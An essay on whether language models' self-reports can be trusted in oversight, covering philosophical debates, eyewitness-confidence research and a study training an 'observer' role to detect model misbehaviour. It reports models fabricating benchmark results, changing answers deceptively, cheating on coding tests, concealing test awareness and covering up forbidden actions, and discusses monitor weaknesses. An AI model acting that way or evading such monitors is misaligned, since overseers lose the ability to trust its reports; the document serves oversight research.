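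The first objection is that training data gives a model no direct route to self-knowledge, but Plunkett's models could partly report weights they had never been told. The second is that a model's knowledge is fixed while mental states change, but models do sometimes report a concept injected a moment earlier. The third is that models deny having inner experience. These denials are poor evidence, since a Qwen model could deny an injection that its middle layers had registered. Cappelen and Dever also dismiss the charge that models merely mimic language, and the "bread" result supports them, because the answer changed while the visible text stayed the same. The remaining objection, that reinforcement learning distorts self-reports, is harder to dismiss. Later training reduced false reports of injected thoughts, but it also seems to have taught models to deny real ones.

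Cappelen and Dever's boldest claim is that models' greater processing power and skill with patterns may give them more sophisticated theories of mind than people have, and so make them more reliable introspectors. The best reply is that an outsider could use a better theory of mind just as well. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, more capable models understood AI assistants in general better, but not themselves in particular. Cappelen and Dever could answer that if people also understand themselves by applying theories, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, it would be unfair not to call it "introspection" when a machine does this better. This is a fair point about the word, but it gives no reason to ask the model rather than a well-informed observer.

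Sarkar (2024) takes the opposite position in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. He argues that if a model has no access to the parameters, training data or activations that produced its answer, its explanation can't reflect them, even inaccurately. He calls this kind of explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is meant to explain.

The argument is valid, but it depends on its conditional premise. The "bread" experiment suggests that a model has some access to its earlier activations. Sarkar also concedes that people rarely explain their behaviour by naming psychological or neural mechanisms. If an explanation has to describe the mechanism, people can't explain themselves either. It is more reasonable to require that an explanation name a factor that affected the behaviour, such as a hint, and models sometimes do this.

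This objection weakens his practical advice less than his theory. Most users can't tell a grounded explanation from an invented one, and he proposes that chatbots warn them. But his suggested wording has the model say that it cannot explain its own behaviour. A model trained to say this would say it every time, including when it could have named the right cause, so the disclaimer would itself be an ungrounded self-report. Having the software display a warning that explanations are often wrong would be safer.

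Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects to lightweight definitions of introspection like Comșa and Shanahan's, arguing in part that introspection needs a subject who persists while it happens. Different hardware may handle successive steps of a conversation, and she compares the character a chatbot presents to a fictional diarist, whose diary may be full of introspection even though no one exists to introspect. But a report about the last few seconds shouldn't need a long-lived self, since a man with severe amnesia can say that he has a headache. Within one conversation, a model's earlier activations can influence its later ones wherever the computation takes place. The experiments don't show whether that is enough continuity for a subject.

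Zakharova's argument about mistaken identity is easier to test. If you feel a pain, you can be wrong about its cause, but you can't sensibly wonder whether the pain is someone else's. If you see a bruised arm in a photograph of a rugby scrum, you can wonder whose arm it is. Zakharova argues that models' self-reports are like the second case, because the text they rely on could equally support a judgement about another system. The temperature experiments are consistent with this, since the models that wrote the sentences did no better than outsiders. So are the Qwen model's reports, which at many layers attributed an injection to another model as often as to itself.

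Injected concepts are a partial exception, because the text contains no sign of them. If introspection must exclude mistaken identity, much of what psychologists test in people doesn't qualify. A woman who defends choosing a photograph she didn't choose mistakenly believes the choice was hers, although Zakharova could reply that the woman is wrong about her past and not about what she is thinking now.

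Zakharova's third objection is that the lightweight account covers any system that monitors and regulates itself, including many that nobody thinks introspect. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whose definition is one of those she criticizes, require the system to represent its current mental states, which should exclude a body's temperature regulation. But they don't specify which of a network's states are mental. Singh's requirement of an internal state about another internal state would be stricter.

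These disputes stem from a disagreement about how to use the human case. Zakharova treats features of human introspection as requirements that anything else must meet. Millière and Rathkopf would start from human abilities and then find out by experiment what a model has instead. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's success merely because its method is unfamiliar, when that method is general and flexible. An odd but general way of adding would meet that standard, unlike a giant table of memorised sums. An odd but general way of knowing oneself would also meet it, although the abilities found so far in models tend to be narrow.

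### Other yardsticks

Most practical questions about a self-report don't require a human baseline. Comparing the report with a verified cause shows whether it is true, and comparing it with an informed outsider's account shows whether it was worth asking the model. But outside an experiment the cause is usually unknown, and comparison with a badly matched outsider gives a misleading result.

Whether to rely on a model's self-reports also depends on how many mistakes are acceptable for the purpose. Suppose a model gives 1,000 verdicts on personal disputes, the user's opinion has swayed 100 of them, and someone uses the model's self-reports to choose which verdicts to recheck. The table applies the rates that Karvonen's team measured in its trained models to this example.

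| Self-report | Swayed verdicts flagged | Other verdicts flagged | Swayed verdicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, explaining its verdict | 61 | 279 | 39 |
| Large model, answering yes or no | 11 | 0 | 89 |
| Small model, answering yes or no | 82 | 81 | 18 |

If rechecking a verdict costs little and a biased one does serious harm, the small model's reports are the most useful of the three, even though about half of its flags are wrong. If every flag leads to an expensive appeal, the large model's 11 correct flags may be better. The choice also depends on how often the opinion sways a verdict. If it had swayed 500 of them, two-thirds of the flags in the first row would be right, instead of fewer than one in five. Knowing whether a person would admit to being swayed 20% or 70% of the time wouldn't help anyone choose among the three.

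A human baseline would help someone deciding whether a person or a model should do a job. The right comparison is with the people who would otherwise do that work, given the same cases and scored the same way. For instance, a company considering replacing its annotators with a model would learn more from testing those annotators than from fifty years of research on students and shoppers.

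## What self-reports can do in oversight

In one test conversation, a user asked the model Qwen3.6-27B for benchmarks showing which of two compilers produced faster programs. The model replied that it had run a test and gave timings of 0.23 seconds for one compiler and 0.18 for the other, although it had run nothing. When a user questioned a similar claim in another conversation, the model stood by it. Both cases come from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which describes an attempt to make the same model's answers more reliable.

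A self-report can fail an overseer in three ways. The model may lack information about what it did or why. It may have the information but withhold it. Or training may have taught it to give the kind of answer that earned a reward, regardless of the information it has. An overseer often can't tell from a transcript which of these happened, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. Rewarding candour can't supply information the model lacks, and a model that withholds information won't become more forthcoming just because its self-knowledge improves.

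Research on confabulation mostly concerns people who don't know their explanations are wrong. The shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings had little reason to hide the influence of position, and confabulation by definition involves no intent to deceive. The main exception is Grassi's participants, who noticed that photographs had been swapped and explained them anyway.

To tell whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't know it, researchers have to find out what it would otherwise have said. The Qwen researchers did this with multiple-choice science questions. The model chose B in 12 of 15 attempts when asked one chemistry question neutrally, but chose A in 4 of 5 when the user first announced a plan to build a weapon. It evidently had an answer and gave a different one. The researchers count this as a lie, judging it against the model's usual answer rather than the correct one.

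### What courts learned about confident witnesses

Courts have long had to deal with sincere but mistaken reports. When Ronald Cotton stood trial for rape in 1985, the victim, Jennifer Thompson, confidently identified him in court as her attacker. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) points out that she had been much less sure at first. She hesitated over the police photographs for nearly five minutes and then said "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after the police confirmed her choice. In 2000 she wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him out.

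Wixted and Wells argue that confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the police follow five rules:

- The line-up contains only one suspect, and the police know that everyone else in it is innocent.
- The suspect doesn't stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the line-up doesn't know who the suspect is.
- The witness says how sure she is straight away.

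In combined data from 15 experiments with fair line-ups and confidence ratings taken promptly, witnesses who picked the suspect and were 90% to 100% sure were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% of the time for those who were 0% to 20% sure. These figures leave out witnesses who picked an innocent stand-in, because the police would know at once that they were wrong. When the suspect stood out in the line-up, even highly confident witnesses were right only about 66% to 88% of the time.

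Feedback distorts witnesses' reports of their confidence the most. A remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised their confidence in a mistaken choice by about one standard deviation, even when researchers asked how sure they had been before hearing it. Most witnesses denied that the remark had influenced their answer, but it had influenced them as much as it had influenced those who admitted it. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were similarly unaware of what had influenced them.

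Later studies reach different conclusions about how widely the 97% figure applies. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) compared a police study in Houston with an online experiment in which 6,230 people saw a culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. In both, poor viewing conditions made confident identifications much rarer, but the few that remained were still accurate. The Houston accuracy figures are estimates from a statistical model, because nobody knows for certain who was guilty in those cases.

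In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed 1,055 children and adults a staged theft through virtual reality headsets and got a different result. High confidence did not predict accuracy, and the researchers couldn't plot the relationship for adults because so few of them were highly confident. Even people who had seen the thieves for longer remembered them poorly. The study is therefore more relevant to very poor conditions, which Wixted and Mickes say are unresolved, than to ordinary ones.

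Some witnesses are also worse judges of themselves than others. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, cite research in which people who were bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. They also dispute the claim that witnesses in wrongful convictions were nearly always unsure at first. Of 161 such cases with trial records, 34 had witnesses who testified that they had initially been uncertain. The police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four. For the rest, the evidence about early confidence is what witnesses remembered at the trial, and feedback distorts this kind of memory. Both sides of the dispute agree that early doubt is a warning and that confidence in the courtroom is worth little as evidence.

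### Questioning a model like a witness

Most of the five rules have a counterpart for models, although only experiments on models can show how much each one helps. An overseer can ask an open question before naming a suspicion, allow "nothing happened" as an answer, and record the model's confidence before asking anything else. Someone who doesn't know which answer would be incriminating can write the questions. For multiple-choice questions, the counterpart of a fair line-up is a set of options that would look equally plausible to anyone who knows how chatbots generally behave.

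Overseers have an advantage over police interviewing a witness. Repeated questioning can permanently change the witness's memory, but a developer can return a conversation with a model to the point before the first question and reword the question.

Feedback is harder to avoid with a chatbot than with a witness. Police can wait to praise a witness until she has made her statement, but raters and automatic graders have already rewarded some of a chatbot's answers over others during training, and starting a new conversation doesn't undo that. Wixted and Wells also assume that the witness is honest. Their 97% figure applies to people identifying faces, so an overseer needs separate figures for each model and each kind of question.

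The value of a confident report also depends on how common the reported thing is. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* illustrates this with two imaginary police precincts. If the police almost never have the right suspect, even a highly confident identification deserves scepticism. If they almost always do, even a hesitant one is strong evidence. Wixted and Mickes estimate that 65% of the Houston line-ups contained an innocent suspect.

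A monitor's flags can be much less reliable when lies are rare than on a balanced test. Among Qwen's answers to science questions, the researchers found 73 lies and 3,983 honest answers, then built a test with 73 of each. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of lies and 20% of honest answers. On the balanced test, 80% of its flags would be right. On the full set, it would flag about 58 lies and 797 honest answers, so only about one flag in fifteen would be right.

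### An observer inside the model

Most developers train a model to be helpful, and the same training produces its statements about itself. The Qwen researchers wanted a channel they could reward only for accuracy, so they added a new role, called the observer, to the usual roles of user and assistant. An overseer can stop a conversation at any point and ask the observer a question, and the observer answers by describing the assistant in the third person. The exchange stays out of the assistant's context, so it can't affect what the assistant does next. Both roles run on the same network, which gives the observer access to the activations behind the assistant's replies.

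The training used only questions whose answers the researchers could check against the assistant's behaviour. In half of the first 49,900 examples, the observer saw a user's message and had to predict something about the reply, such as its opening phrase. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these questions and answers after reading five of the assistant's replies. In the other half, the researchers told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The observer saw the reply without the instruction and had to answer questions about it. About 15% of these trait examples had flawed labels, because the answer quoted a reply other than the one the observer saw.

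In a second stage, the observer learned to reason in writing before it answered. Some questions came from CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues built to test how edits to a prompt change a model's behaviour. The observer had to estimate how often a behaviour would occur after an edit, and its reward was

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is its estimate and y is the measured rate. If the behaviour occurs 20% of the time, an estimate of 30% earns 0.99 and an estimate of 90% earns 0.51. Other questions were multiple choice, with wrong options taken from four other models' replies to the same message. This comes close to a fair line-up, because knowing what chatbots tend to say isn't enough to pick out what this one would say.

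The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour absent from its training. They compared it with several alternatives, including a version of the assistant fine-tuned on general examples of honest answers. The last column shows that version's scores when they also instructed it in a system prompt to disclose its thoughts and motives truthfully. Each score is an AUROC, the chance of ranking a random case of the behaviour above a random case without it.

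| Behaviour to detect | Items | Observer | Honesty training plus prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's opinion changed the verdict on a personal dispute | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| The assistant changed its usual answer because the user had a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| A coding agent's next step would cheat on its tests | 40 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| The assistant falsely claimed to be human or to have run code | 400 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
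| An irrelevant note about a bet would shift a numerical estimate | 262 | 0.890 | 0.767 |

On average, the observer did better than every other method.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant answers for itself | 0.877 |
| Honesty training, without the extra prompt | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger outside model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
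| A decoder that answers questions about the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Some of these results rest on little data. The cheating test has 20 examples of each kind, which make 400 pairs. The observer ordered 394 pairs correctly, and the honesty-trained model with the prompt ordered 386. Each example belongs to 20 pairs, so a single odd transcript could account for the difference. The 262 items about bets all derive from nine estimation questions, such as the number of black spots on all the world's giraffes. Every result concerns one model, which wrote its replies without reasoning first.

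A more practical limitation is that the score of 0.907 comes from the probabilities the network gives to the permitted answers before the observer writes anything. When the observer reasoned in writing and stated a percentage, it scored 0.719 before the second stage of training and 0.823 after it, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. Someone who could read only the observer's words would therefore have done as well with an outsider. The researchers suspect that the written scores are lower because a stated percentage is too coarse. They did not test the accuracy of the observer's longer explanations, which an investigator would most want.

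### Whether the observer had privileged access

To test whether sharing a network with the assistant helps, the researchers trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same examples about Qwen. They report mean scores of 0.684 and 0.647, though the best average for Inkling-Small in their detailed results is 0.663. They take the large gap between these scores and the observer's as evidence of privileged access.

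The gap is hard to interpret, because both trained outsiders also did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training on Qwen. The difference is greatest for false claims, where GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and the trained outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5. Detecting these claims takes no inside information. In one of them, the assistant tells another player in an online game that it is "a real, flesh-and-blood player". The trained outsiders are capable models, so something other than a lack of inside information must explain their low scores.

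The problem may lie in the training or in how the researchers read off the answers. On one version of the betting questions, Inkling-Small always put less than 95% of its probability on the permitted answers, which suggests that the format didn't suit it. A trained outsider also did poorly at predicting features of Qwen's next reply, although it had trained on thousands of such questions. It got 43% right, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3 and 63% for the observer. The researchers don't report how either larger model scored before training, so the training could have made them worse. An outsider would be convincing if it still caught the obvious lies after training.

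Privileged access remains a reasonable explanation for part of the observer's success. The observer's biggest gains were on personal disputes and bets, where the question is what the assistant would have said to a different prompt. The transcript doesn't contain that answer, but the observer might work it out by simulating its own reply to the other prompt, as Binder and colleagues suggested their models did. The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has learned a good model of the assistant's behaviour. The difference might not matter to an overseer if the reports are accurate, but a learned model of past behaviour is more likely to fail when the behaviour changes.

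### Candour and self-knowledge

The honesty training result helps distinguish an assistant that lacks information from one that has it but doesn't report it. The training examples of honest answers contained no information about how Qwen behaves, yet they raised the mean score from 0.776 to 0.864. The simplest explanation is that the assistant already had much of the relevant information and hadn't used it in its answers.

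With the extra prompt, the honesty-trained model reached 0.884. It did slightly better than the observer on disputes and on lies about science, and tied with it on false claims. The observer's remaining lead comes almost entirely from the questions about bets, where the model has to know that its estimate would fall if a high one meant a donation to a bad cause. Training on checkable questions apparently supplied this knowledge, which honesty can't, but nine estimation questions are a small basis for that conclusion.

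A related method, confession training, rewards a model for admitting to misbehaviour. Joglekar and colleagues described a version in 2025. The method has the same limit, because a model can only confess to what it knows it did. The Qwen researchers add that such training covers one kind of report, fixed in advance, while overseers want to ask many kinds of questions. Rewarding admissions could also make them less informative. After Karvonen's team trained a small Qwen model to explain itself, the model said the user's opinion had influenced it about as often when the opinion hadn't as when it had, so its admissions were almost no help in telling the two cases apart.

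Training pressure can also spread from one part of a model to another. After the observer's training, the score for questioning the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers can't say whether the assistant had learned to report on itself or had changed its behaviour in ways that were easier to spot. Both probably contributed, since its replies had become shorter and it gave way to users' opinions somewhat less consistently.

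This influence was welcome, but it suggests the assistant and the observer aren't independent. If later training taught the assistant to mislead people, the observer might change too. The researchers didn't test models with hidden aims. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might then learn to behave in ways the observer misses.

In a variation on the experiment, the researchers trained the assistant to answer for itself, with no separate observer. This made the activation decoder much worse at detecting false claims to have run code, and its score fell from 0.858 to 0.684. Nobody knows why, but the result means that improving one way of checking a model can weaken another.

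### Reading activations instead of asking

Activation decoders are an alternative to self-report because they don't depend on whether the model will answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a decoder that uses two copies of a model. One copy turns a set of activations into text, and the other is meant to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. It doesn't directly reward text for being true or readable, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

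When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this tool found cases where the model believed it was in a test and didn't say so. This is the kind of information an overseer is least likely to get by asking the model. The researchers confirmed the findings by independent methods, which matters because a decoder can also produce fluent but false statements.

Decoders have done less well at explaining why a model acted as it did. The three tools that Karvonen's team tested, including this one, did not help predict the effects of prompt edits, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. Yet in earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped investigators uncover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A hidden quirk may leave a clear trace in the activations, but explaining a particular answer requires relating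 it to the prompt, which the tools rarely did.

In the Qwen study, a different type of decoder scored below the outside monitor on average but predicted features of the next reply better than any other method. It got 71% of those questions right, compared with the monitor's 63%. Since each method does better on some questions, an overseer with access to the network can use both.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic expects to need such tools more. As models improve, they can reason more without writing it down, so people who read only their replies and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. After real incidents, some of which have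 involved attempts to cover up forbidden actions, investigators also increasingly need to know what the model was "thinking". Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Which reports can count as evidence

A self-report can serve as evidence when someone has measured how often the same model answers the same kind of question correctly. Without that measurement, an investigator can use it only as a lead. The table applies this distinction to the questions overseers are most likely to ask.

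| Question | Value of the answer | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | Lead | Logs, files and test results |
| How sure are you? | Evidence, if the model's confidence has proved informative on similar questions | Questions with known answers |
| What do you generally prefer? | Lead, or evidence after testing | A new set of choices |
| Why did you do that? | Lead | Rerunning the prompt without the suspected cause |
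| What would you do if the situation were different? | Lead | Running the altered situation |
| What is happening inside you? | Lead | Changing the internal state and seeing whether the report changes |
| Did you break a rule? | An admission is a lead, and a denial is worth little | Logs, and a monitor that doesn't rely on the model's account |

For many of these questions, checking is easier with a model than with a person. If a user suspects that her opinion swayed the model's verdict, she can delete the opinion and ask again several times. Even a full investigation by Karvonen's system, which tries 5 to 15 edits to a prompt, costs about one or two dollars. Asking the model why is still useful because the model can suggest a cause that nobody had thought to remove.

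Rerunning an agent helps less when it has worked for hours on files that have since changed, or has dealt with people who won't repeat what they did. Self-reports are most valuable in these cases, but also hardest to check. An overseer can still use them to decide which transcripts to read first, if she knows the model's error rates and roughly how common the problem is. A method like the observer suits this job well because it can rank transcripts by how likely they are to contain the problem, without explaining them.

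Reports about internal states need the strictest check. The replacement test that Tang and colleagues used can expose a model that guesses from the text, but a model should also pass on values that haven't been replaced. If it passes only on replaced values, it may be detecting the disturbance while being unable to read its ordinary states. Preference reports like those of Plunkett's models are easier to check, because an overseer can compare them with new choices without knowing how the model arrived at them.

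Admissions and denials deserve different weights, which depend on the model. When asked yes-or-no questions, Karvonen's large Qwen model made few admissions but no false ones, so its admission is good evidence, but its denial gives an overseer almost no information. The small model admitted more often, but sometimes falsely, so an overseer needs to check its admissions as well as its denials. An overseer shouldn't close an inquiry because a model denies wrongdoing, unless the model has reliably admitted to similar acts in tests where the overseer already knew what it had done.
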